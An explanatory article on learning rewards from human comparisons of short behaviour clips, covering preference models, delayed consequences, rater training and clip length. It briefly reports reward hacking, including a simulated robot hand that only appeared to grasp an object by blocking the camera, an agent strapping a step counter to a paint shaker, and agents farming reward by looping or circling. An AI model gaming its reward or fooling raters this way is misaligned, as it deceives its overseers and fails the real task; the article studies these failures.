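# Judging long-run behaviour from comparisons of short clips

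## What raters compare, and what a short clip leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a temperature reading, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

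Designers usually make late rewards count for less. They pick a discount factor, written $\gamma$ and slightly below 1, and multiply each reward by $\gamma$ once for every step it lies in the future. The agent then maximises

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead still count, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps here. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total discounted reward still to come from any state. A chess program with a good value function will give up a rook for a winning position, because the estimate is higher after the sacrifice than before.

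In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for other tasks somebody has to write a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what that formula would be for a household robot or a car in city traffic. A slightly wrong formula invites reward hacking, where the agent scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. People who cannot write the formula can often still tell good behaviour from bad, and choosing the better of two examples is easier still than scoring either one. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the developers report spending two hours writing a reward formula for a simulated robot's backflip. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that had learned from less than an hour of a person's choices.

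### How comparisons become a reward

The backflip came out of a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which runs in a loop. Researchers now often cite it as the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its unit is the clip, or "trajectory segment" in the paper, which is a stretch of consecutive observations and actions that a rater can watch as a short film.

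1. The agent acts under its current policy, which at the start is random, and the software stores what happens.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips out of this record and shows them to a rater. It favours pairs on which several copies of the reward model (step 4) disagree.
3. The rater picks the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards a "can't tell".
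4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give every single step a number, in such a way that the totals over the clips fit the raters' choices.
5. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise those numbers. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

All five steps run at the same time throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the answers at the beginning, the results could be bizarre. One agent playing Pong, a simple tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

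Step 4 needs an assumption about how raters choose, because they never give numbers themselves. Such an assumption is a preference model. The team took theirs from statistics, where Bradley and Terry had proposed it in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ for the reward model's number. The chance that the rater prefers the first clip is then

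$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The chance that a rater prefers the first clip depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. If the first clip leads by 1, it is 73%, and if it leads by 3, it is 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted chances match the recorded answers as closely as possible, as measured by cross-entropy. The team also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better.

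The sum in the formula covers only the steps in the clip, so it leaves out whatever happens afterwards. Other researchers have since interpreted raters' answers differently. The formula also doesn't discount later steps within the clip, so a good moment counts the same whether it comes early or late.

The team used clips of 1 to 2 seconds to save raters' time, and raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer each comparison. The team collected 700 comparisons for each of a set of simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move to the right, and 5,500 for each of seven Atari video games. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of raters' time. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers nearly matched those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Some agents equalled or beat those trained on the real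 score, but the Qbert agent trained with human raters never got past the first level. The team thought this might be because short clips of Qbert are confusing.

These savings come from the reward model. Raters judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the model scored the rest. According to OpenAI, a rater gave about 900 answers to teach a simulated robot to backflip, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

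In 2026, comparisons are used mainly to train language models, and the rater, who may be another model, usually compares two written answers instead of two video clips. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes says that training starts with imitation of human text, followed by reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

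### A cost that arrives nine months later

A second or two of video is usually enough to tell whether an agent is hopping, flipping or shooting down enemy ships well. The agents' horizons were somewhat longer than the clips. The Atari agents had a discount factor of 0.99, which gave an effective horizon of 100 steps, or about 7 seconds of play, while the clips lasted 1.7 seconds. The robots' factor of 0.995 gave 200 steps, or 5 to 20 seconds depending on the task. A designer can set the agent's horizon separately from the clip length and make it far longer. In principle, an agent can work towards a result months away, far beyond the length of any clip, as long as the reward model scores that result correctly when it comes.

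In an invented example, an agent looks after a building with a boiler. A service visit costs 1 unit, paid immediately. Skipping it raises the chance of a failure nine months later from 0 to 10%, and a failure costs 50 units. Skipping the visit saves 1 unit but costs 5 on average, so the agent should book it.

Suppose a rater compares two clips from the day of the decision. In one, an engineer arrives, works on the boiler and leaves a bill. In the other, nothing happens. If each unit of cost subtracts one unit of reward, the clips total −1 and 0, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the rater prefers the skipped visit 73% of the time. The rater has judged the contents of the clips correctly, but the 5 units appear in neither clip.

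Information about the failure can still reach the reward model, by recognition or by forecast.

Nine months later, another clip shows a cold building and water on the cellar floor. The rater marks it as far worse than a clip of an ordinary day, and the reward model learns to give such scenes a large negative score. The rater only has to recognise the failure, and doesn't need to know about boilers or that anyone skipped a visit. Once the reward model has learned what a failure looks like, it can score later ones without a rater. The learning algorithm alone has to connect the flooded cellar with the decision made nine months earlier.

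A rater can judge a first-day clip by forecasting what will happen after it ends. A rater who knows what neglected boilers tend to do will mark a skipped visit as worse, although nothing bad has happened yet. The penalty then falls on the action itself, so training doesn't have to trace a later failure back to it. But the judgment is only as good as the rater's estimate of the risk. If a visit counts as a loss of 1 and a failure as a loss of 50, the visit is worthwhile when skipping it would raise the risk of failure by more than 2 percentage points. A rater who believes the increase is only 1 point will sincerely prefer the skipped visit, and seeing more clips of the same day won't change that rater's mind.

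The 2017 raters were told not to predict what would happen after a clip. For the robot tasks, their instructions were to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. If a clip began just after the agent died, they were to treat it as average play, because the clip didn't show the death. This rule is sensible when the consequences follow within seconds and another clip will show them. In the boiler example, however, it requires the rater to prefer the skipped visit.

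Even so, raters in effect gave some credit for results they expected but had not yet seen, and this helped the agent learn. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from in the true score. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained on the score with the same type of algorithm. But the raters were looking a few seconds ahead in a game they had played for five minutes beforehand, which is weak evidence about anyone's ability to account for a boiler failure nine months away.

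The agent may also learn only to look promising. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between it and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let raters judge depth. This worked because the hand's true position was already in the scene and only the camera angle hid it. A better view of the clip can't show raters an outcome that is still nine months away.

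In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton object to the forecasting route in general. They complain that experts approve or reject an agent's actions "in absence of their consequences", so the agent can never discover a strategy that its raters underrate. They would prefer signals that measure what the action did, including human reports. A person who has eaten the cake and says it was tasty gives better evidence than an expert who has read the recipe. That is recognition, and it works well for cake because people can taste the result within hours of baking.

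The 5,500 comparisons for one Atari game add up to about 5 hours of film. The boiler's nine months contain more than 6,500 hours, so the same effort would cover less than a thousandth of the period. The 2017 software looked for clips on which copies of the reward model disagreed, but this helps only if the record contains a failure. Nine out of ten skipped visits lead to none, so the record from any one building would most likely suggest that skipping did no harm.

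### An agent with one unbroken life

Most current systems avoid the worst of this problem because their tasks are short. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to operate in a continuous stream of experience. For example, a health adviser might follow a person's sleep and diet over many months, and its individual steps may do no good or even some harm in the short term. They suggest that such an agent's reward could come from a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, outputs a single number, and changes as the user reports being satisfied or not. This is close to a reward model in the 2017 sense, except that it runs continuously.

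Byrnes works on one version of this future, brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns throughout its life from an explicit reward signal, as he thinks the brain does. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he locates the human reward signal mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He argues that every human desire, including compassion, comes from this signal directly or indirectly. (Many evolutionary psychologists would reject his view that the cortex learns everything else from scratch.) Programmers building such an AI would have to fill a "reward function slot" in its code, and one candidate is a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons. Byrnes doubts that a reward function of this kind would be safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to Silver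 and Sutton, he imagines an agent that is rewarded for its user's daily steps and so takes the step counter and straps it to a paint shaker.

The gap between the clip and the consequence matters most for a brain-like AGI whose drive is such a reward model. A language model has learned from human text that boilers need servicing, so it may recommend the visit whatever its raters preferred. On Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI does not copy people in this way. It can learn from the same text that neglected boilers fail, but whether it cares depends on the reward. Careful early training would not solve this, because Byrnes expects an agent that keeps learning in the real world to drift towards whatever its reward favours there, much as grown children drop their parents' rules once they live in a distant city. If the reward model keeps scoring quiet days above service visits, the agent will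 gradually lose the habit of booking visits. Its life also has no natural point at which to stop, add up the results and start again. The Atari agents of 2017 received no signal that a game had ended either, so they experienced play as one continuous episode, but the game still reset after every loss and the agents could easily try again. An agent with a single life in the real world chooses plans by its value function, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the plan has run, which Byrnes points out is too late for some plans.

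## What a preference between two clips tells the learner

Suppose a rater compares the two clips from the boiler's first day and picks the one without a service visit. The rater may not care about a cold building nine months from now, may care a great deal but not expect the boiler to fail, or may be following instructions like those of 2017 and ignoring whatever comes after the clip. The software records the same answer in all three cases, but the agent should skip the visit only if the rater doesn't care.

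One answer isn't enough to tell which kind of rater gave it, so what the agent learns depends on the preference model the designers assume. Researchers have proposed three main models, which score a clip by its partial return, its bootstrapped return or its regret.

### Three ways to score a clip

Each model gives both clips a score, which replaces the clip's total in the Bradley-Terry formula. A lead of 1 still means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 4 means 98%. The models differ only in how they define the score. In the formulas below, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, meaning the agent's whole situation, and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The clip lasts $T$ steps and ends in state $s_T$.

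The partial return is the plain sum from the 2017 method, with nothing added for what follows:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how odd it can be to compare clips by partial return. Its example has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened in it yet.

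The bootstrapped return adds the rater's own estimate of all the reward still to come after the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Here $V$ is the rater's value function, which may be badly wrong.

Regret is the alternative that Knox and colleagues prefer. It compares each action with the best one available at that moment. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect on average from state $s$. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total from taking action $a$ first and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Then

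$$\mathrm{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The best action adds nothing to the sum, and a worse action adds the expected return it loses relative to the best one. Lower regret is better, so the score is the negative of the regret.

With the boiler's costs of 1 unit for a visit and 50 for a failure, and ignoring discounting, the models give these results:

| Score behind the rater's answer | Serviced clip | Skipped clip | Chance of choosing the serviced clip |
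|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| Bootstrapped return, rater believes the risk is 10% | −1 | −5 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return, rater believes the risk is 2% | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return, rater believes the risk is 1% | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Minus the regret, at the true risk of 10% | 0 | −4 | 98% |

A rater who looks ahead and knows the true risk almost always picks the visit. The preference flips when the rater believes the risk is 2%, the level at which visiting and not visiting are equally worthwhile.

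The regret row shows how far each choice falls short of the best value, $V^*$. The best choice on the first day is to pay for the visit, so $V^*$ is −1. The visit therefore has a regret of 0, and skipping, which is worth −5, has a regret of 4.

### Starting points and luck

It is no accident that regret and a well-informed bootstrapped return both give 98%. If chance plays no part inside the clip, Knox and colleagues show that the regret simplifies to

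$$\mathrm{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

The bracketed expression is the bootstrapped return of a rater with a perfect forecast. The term before it depends only on the clip's starting state, so it cancels when both clips start in the same state.

The value of the starting state doesn't cancel when the clips come from different buildings. Suppose the first clip shows a boiler that an earlier caretaker ruined. It has a 10% risk of failing that no visit can remove, so the agent sensibly leaves it alone. The second clip shows a new boiler and an agent that pays 1 unit for a pointless visit. The bootstrapped returns are −5 and −1, so a rater who compares them picks the second clip 98% of the time. The regrets are 0 and 1, so a rater who compares those picks the first clip 73% of the time. Bootstrapped returns favour the agent that made the worse choice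 because they include each boiler's starting condition, which regret leaves out.

Luck also makes the two scores differ. If the clips ran for the whole nine months, nine skipped visits out of ten would end without a failure, and each of those clips would total 0, against −1 for the serviced boiler. The bootstrapped return depends on the outcome, so it would be higher for these skips than for servicing. The regret of skipping would still be 4, because skipping is worse on average, whether or not the boiler fails in a particular clip.

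Knox and colleagues prove that this limits what a learner can infer from a rater's answers. In their example, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. A rater who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. The ranking is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. So the learner can't work out whether to gamble, however many such answers it gets.

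The boiler example has the same problem. A perfectly consistent rater prefers nine quiet months without a visit to nine quiet months with one, and ranks a failure last. That ranking is the same whether the penalty for a failure is 5 units or 50, but the agent should skip the visit at 5 and book it at 50.

A less consistent rater helps the learner, because the frequency of the rater's slips shows how large the gap between two clips is. If a failure carries a penalty of 5, the Bradley-Terry rater prefers it to the serviced boiler about 2% of the time. At a penalty of 25 or 50, this practically never happens, so the learner can't tell the two penalties apart. This method therefore can't measure how bad the worst outcomes are, and those matter most over a long life.

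In their analysis, preferences based on partial return also can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, because it leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged. But in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the constant can reverse what the agent should do. An agent that gets −1 per step should hurry to the goal, while one that gets +1 should stay away from it. If the task continues forever whatever the agent does, the constant doesn't change the agent's best behaviour.

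The other blind spot arises with single-step clips. They contain no later step to discount, so under the partial return, answers about them can't be used to infer the discount factor, and the designer has to pick one without evidence. Under regret, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers covering every pair of clips are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies, even if nobody knows the discount factor. The proof assumes that raters know the best action.

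### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested whether people answer this way, using a game with a delivery van. The van moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 map. Each move subtracts 1 unit on ordinary road and 2 on brick, coins add 1, and roadblocks subtract 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. The team recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them these rules with the amounts given in dollars, and let them drive the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

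The team then used the true rewards to test how well each preference model predicted the answers, measured by cross-entropy loss (lower is better). Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. At those losses, the partial-return model typically gave the answer people chose a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model is clearly better, but neither predicts individual answers well.

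A more direct test used only pairs with the same gap in partial return. People's answers had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with how much more one clip had improved the van's prospects than the other. If people counted only the reward inside the clip, there should have been no correlation.

The better fit mattered most when answers were scarce. The team split the data into smaller training sets and learned a reward function from each. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. The team had also collected part of the data solely to help the partial return model. Without those answers, that model produced driving worse than random moves.

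So people do take the future into account when they can foresee it. In this game they could see the whole map, knew every price, and faced no chance events. The boiler rater has none of these advantages. Because the game involved no chance, judging the van's decisions and judging its prospects give the same answer, so the results can't show which of the two people were doing.

### When the reward model learns a verdict on decisions

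Most designers still fit reward models as if raters judged each clip by adding up the reward inside it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters actually answer by regret, such a model learns each action's advantage, which is the negative of that action's regret. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and all other actions have negative advantages. In the boiler example, the visit has an advantage of 0 and skipping it has an advantage of −4.

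Mistaking these numbers for rewards would be harmless if they were exact. An agent could then collect at most 0 at each step, which it would get by always taking the best action. It wouldn't need to plan, since even an agent that looks only one step ahead would book the boiler visit. Knox and colleagues offer this as a reason why the standard method works so well even though it describes people poorly.

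The 2017 Enduro result looks like an example of this. The raters gave credit for progress, so the reward model learned to reward progress even before the agent had overtaken any cars.

Interpreting the learned number as an advantage also makes sense of how companies train chat assistants. Raters compare single replies, and the training then treats each reply as if no conversation followed, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. That choice is arbitrary if the learned number is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the rater's judgment of a reply already accounts for where the conversation is heading.

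Real reward models contain errors, however, and Knox and colleagues trace the harm to states where the highest learned number isn't 0, and to loops, where the agent's behaviour brings it back to where it began. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives +5 for rescuing a neglected boiler. Skipping a visit scores −4, the rescue scores +5, and the boiler returns to its original condition, so each loop adds 1 to the total. An agent that maximises its total will neglect and rescue the boiler for as long as it runs. An agent that takes the action with the highest number in each state avoids this loop, because a visit scores 0 and a skip scores −4. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler agent for learned advantages.

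Knox had found a similar problem years earlier. In TAMER, a system that he and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent and presses buttons to reward or punish it. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without looking further ahead. Knox and Stone later tried having agents maximize the total human reward over longer periods. People tend to reward more than they punish, so in tasks that end at a goal, such agents could collect more reward by circling than by finishing. Human reward often worked best when the agent gave little or no weight to future rewards.

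A short-sighted agent can act well if its rater's judgements already account for future consequences, but it is then only as far-sighted as the rater. If the rater believes the boiler's risk of failure is 1%, skipping the visit looks best and scores 0, while making the visit scores −0.5. A later failure won't correct these scores, because under a pure regret model a flooded cellar also scores 0 as long as the agent responds to it well. The agent is making no mistake at that moment. Raters who judge purely by regret therefore can't teach the agent that a failure is bad by recognising one when it happens.

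Raters who answer by bootstrapped return cause a different error in a reward model that assumes partial returns. They mark down a skipped visit for the failure they expect, then mark down the failure itself if it happens, and the reward model adds the two penalties. Suppose a visit has a price of 1 unit and removes a risk of 1.2 percentage points, worth 0.6 units. The visit isn't worth having, and the rater's answers correctly put it 0.4 below skipping. But the agent also expects to lose 0.6 from the failure itself if it skips, so it books the visit. Double counting lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a visit from 2 percentage points to 1. This is a mild fault in a caretaker, but an agent that counted every feared consequence twice would be far too cautious about anything with a distant risk.

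### Separating what raters want from what they expect

Marklund and Van Roy try to remove the rater's forecast from the reward altogether. They jointly fit the reward $r$ and the rater's value function $V$ to the answers. The learner then discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and its own knowledge of the world.

A single comparison cannot separate what a rater values from what the rater believes about the future. If a rater picks the serviced clip 38% of the time, the rater may believe the risk is 1%, or may equally be ignoring the future and thinking a visit costs half a unit. Other comparisons can distinguish these explanations, especially pairs of clips that end in the same state, since $V$ then cancels. For example, one clip might show a visit today and the other a quiet day in a building whose engineer came yesterday, so that both end with a serviced boiler. If the rater picks today's visit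 27% of the time, the visit costs 1 unit, whatever the rater believes about boilers. Comparing a clip of a failure and its repair with another that ends in the same state gives the 50 units in the same way. With both numbers, a learner given the true risk of 10% will book the visit, even though its rater would have skipped it.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two assumptions, which they call axioms.

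1. Some reward function captures what the rater wants over endless futures, and over gambles between them. The comparison uses total reward with a discount factor that approaches 1, so a distant month counts as much as the present one. This suits an agent with one unbroken life.
2. The rater has a fixed picture of how the world works and how the agent will go on behaving. The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when, on that picture, the endless future that starts with it is the better one.

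The theorem states that some pair of $r$ and $V$ then reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips, and that in every such pair, ranking endless futures by $r$ gives the order the rater would give. This holds even if the rater's picture of the world is wrong.

In a simulation, a robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid, and two simulated raters both want it in the top right corner. One of them wrongly believes that the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so every corner seems close to the goal. The two raters give different answers about three-step clips, but the method still recovers the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 answers to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game, even though the grid has only 25 squares.

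Learning slows as the stakes of the rater's forecast rise. It slowed markedly when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the rater's value function by 2, 4 and 8, and sped up again when they showed only clips that ended in the same state. That is hard to do for the decision whether to service the boiler, because a serviced and an unserviced boiler are in different states until the nine months have passed. The forecast is also largest, compared with anything in the clip, when the rater is judging long-run behaviour.

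The theorem can still apply when a rater forecasts badly, but bad forecasts tend to come with other problems that violate its assumptions. The second assumption requires the rater's picture to stay fixed, but someone who watches a few neglected boilers fail will raise their estimate of the risk. Marklund and Van Roy leave raters who learn from the clips as an extension. The assumption also requires that, in the rater's picture, the effects of any clip eventually fade. A boiler can be replaced, but a rater who fears that the agent might do permanent damage doesn't meet this requirement, at least without the fictitious states that Marklund and Van Roy add to extend their result to some awkward cases.

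The method also relies on raters recognising a good or bad result when a clip contains one. If the recorded behaviour includes no failures, the learner has no way to estimate how bad a failure is.

The most serious gap is that people may not answer by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy compare what happens when raters follow one model and the learner assumes another, and they find that assuming bootstrapped return is the safest choice. It recovers the right reward even from raters who use the partial return, because such raters behave as if $V$ were zero everywhere. But if raters judge decisions, as regret requires, and have false beliefs about the world, none of the three learning methods recovers what they want. Results from the delivery game favoured regret over the partial return, and the raters in Marklund and Van Roy's experiments were simulated. Their theorem is therefore a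 good reason to want raters who answer by bootstrapped return, but it isn't evidence that such raters exist.

### Training and prompting the raters

Designers can also try to get people to answer as a chosen preference model predicts, rather than look for a model that fits how they already answer. The 2017 instruction to judge only events in the clip was an informal attempt to do this. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, first released in 2025, revised April 2026) tested the idea with randomised experiments on the delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) An attempt to influence people counted as successful if the target model predicted their answers better than it predicted a control group's.

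In their first experiment, one group of 39 people saw each clip's partial return and another group of 43 saw its regret. Each group's preferences fit the model based on the number they saw more closely than did the preferences of 42 people who saw neither (p < 0.01 for both). This shows only that people's preferences can be influenced, because anyone who could calculate these numbers wouldn't need raters.

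The next experiment used worked examples and practice to teach people to calculate either regret or the partial return, then had them judge clips without help. With 10 people per group, the training again shifted answers towards the target model (p < 0.01 for both). Teaching regret also improved the learned rewards, but teaching the partial return made them worse. The team thinks this is because the right reward is hard to identify from preferences based on the partial return. In the 2025 version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that with larger training sets, even the partial-return method often performed best when it learned from the answers of people trained in regret.

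The training only partly carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth under different rules. People trained in the partial return still followed it (p < 0.01). People trained in regret followed regret no more closely than the control group did, and they reported more trouble concentrating. The team suspects fatigue, and also notes that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, more closely than the people trained in the partial return followed the partial return.

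The simplest intervention changed only the question. Each group had 9 people, and the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" A second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its preferences moved slightly towards the partial return (p < 0.05). A third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and its preferences moved slightly towards regret, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

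In a version of the game with random tunnels, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. The team wanted people's choices to follow a score close to the bootstrapped return. The wording did not shift choices significantly towards that score, but it did shift them significantly towards regret, which the team had not intended.

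| Intervention | Shift towards the partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new game | Yes (p < 0.01) | None |
| Rewording the question | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |
| Rewording, game with chance | Not tested | Small, not significant |

These groups were small and selected. In the experiment on wording, the team discarded the data of 33 out of 60 people, mostly because they had failed a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep. A company with thousands of hired raters might find weaker effects, or might have to pay for more training.

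Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting separate sets of answers under different preference models, which may be the study's most useful suggestion for a long-running agent because it removes the need to find one right question. Answers about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. In the boiler's case, one group of raters could compare a flooded cellar with an engineer's bill, and another could judge whether skipping the visit was wise. The second group would still need a good estimate of the risk. The players of the delivery game learned every price and rule before they judged any clips, but a rater won't learn that neglected boilers fail one time in ten from how the question is worded.

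## Choosing how long the clips should be

Longer clips show raters some of the consequences they would otherwise have to predict. A rater who knows nothing about boilers could still judge the skipped visit correctly if the clip ran until the boiler failed. A designer who worries about distant consequences will therefore want longer clips. But longer clips take more time to watch and can be harder to understand, and raters still give only one answer per comparison.

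### Context and viewing time

A clip can be too short for a rater to understand. Christiano and colleagues often found longer Atari clips easier to compare, because a single frame gives the rater little context. They suspected that their Qbert agent failed for the same reason. The problem is larger for a caretaker agent, because a clip of an engineer leaving the cellar could follow a routine service or an emergency repair.

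Raters needed a while to work out what was going on even in very short clips. With longer clips, the time they took grew roughly linearly with the length of the clip. The team tried to choose the shortest length in the linear range. Cutting clips below that length removes footage but saves hardly any time, while lengthening them adds to the time raters need. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the Atari clips lasted 25 steps.

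This rule makes good use of raters' time, but the clip length it gives doesn't depend on when consequences arrive. The boiler clips would be the same length whether the failure came nine seconds or nine months after the skipped visit.

Some earlier researchers asked people to compare whole runs instead of clips. Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons with less than 10 times as much human time, so each answer took less than a tenth as long. The earlier tasks were much simpler, however, so these figures show that short clips are quick to judge, but not how useful each answer is.

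### How much one answer is worth

On the robot tasks, the 2017 team also tried clips of a single step, and the agents did much worse. Each one-step comparison gave the reward model less information, so the team would have needed significantly more of them to get the same results. Rater confusion can't explain the difference, because a program gave the 700 answers in this test by looking up the true reward. Single steps also lead to more ties. In a game where points are rare, two randomly chosen steps usually both score nothing, while two clips of 25 steps are more likely to differ.

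Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were generally significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A one-minute clip has 40 times the footage of a 1.5-second clip, but the rater still only says which of two clips is better.

Knox and colleagues varied the length more systematically, using simulated raters and 30 random maps of their delivery game. Each clip showed a van making between 1 and 20 random moves from a random starting square. They used between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. One set of raters answered by partial return and another by regret, and the learner always assumed the model its raters used. The team then counted the maps on which the learned reward led to nearly optimal driving, and checked whether longer clips raised that number.

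| Simulated raters | Rank correlation between clip length and success | Effect of longer clips |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, no errors | 0.80 (p = 0.016) | Large improvement |
| Partial return, random errors | 0.51 (p = 0.016) | Modest improvement |
| Regret, no errors | 0.25 (p = 0.22) | None found |
| Regret, random errors | 0.47 (p = 0.016) | Very small improvement |

Longer clips add little when raters answer by regret, because these raters have already taken the future into account for every move. Raters who answer by partial return learn about a consequence only if the clip reaches it. With error-free raters, regret gave better results than partial return at most of the shorter lengths, but the two models did about equally well at 20 moves.

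But no fixed length is always enough for a rater who counts only what is in the clip. Knox and colleagues show how to construct, for any length, a task that is one step too long. Suppose clips last two steps, and the agent can either quit a job immediately, for a penalty of 3, or finish it in three steps. If each step carries a penalty of 0.9, finishing adds up to 2.7 and is the better choice. If each step carries a penalty of 1.1, finishing adds up to 3.3 and the agent should quit. Two steps of work add up to 1.8 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, both less than the penalty for quitting. An error-free rater therefore ranks all the two-step clips in the same order in both cases, and the rankings don't show whether the agent should finish. Three-step clips would show this, but then a four-step job could cause the same problem.

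### When longer clips teach less

A learner estimates how much better one way of acting is than another from how often the rater mistakenly prefers the worse one. With longer clips, the rater may make no such mistakes, and the learner then can't estimate the difference. Suppose one way of acting earns either 0.1 or 0.2 more reward per step than another. Over 10 steps, the rater prefers it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the learner can tell the cases apart. Over 100 steps, the rater prefers it more than 99.99% of the time in both cases.

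Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, prove how costly this can be. In their model, every run lasts $H$ steps and the software cuts it into $m$ clips of equal length. A rater gives each clip a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up rises with the clip's total reward along the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The team measured how much reward the agent loses during training, compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Their guarantee on this loss contains the factor

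$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a single step can bring. Since $H/m$ is the length of a clip, the factor grows exponentially with clip length. The team also proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size.

In the simulations, runs lasted 100 steps and $r_{\max}$ was 0.5. The factor is about 3.5 if the software cuts each run into 20 clips, and about 72 billion if the rater judges the whole run at once. These figures come from the guarantee rather than from measured losses, but the measured losses also rose very steeply as the clips got longer.

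Du and colleagues found that clip length hardly mattered when the rater could report a clip's total reward, with some noise, instead of giving a thumbs up or down. Longer clips mean fewer reports, but each report covers more of the run, and the two effects roughly cancel. So the harm from longer clips comes from reducing a long stretch of behaviour to a single yes or no.

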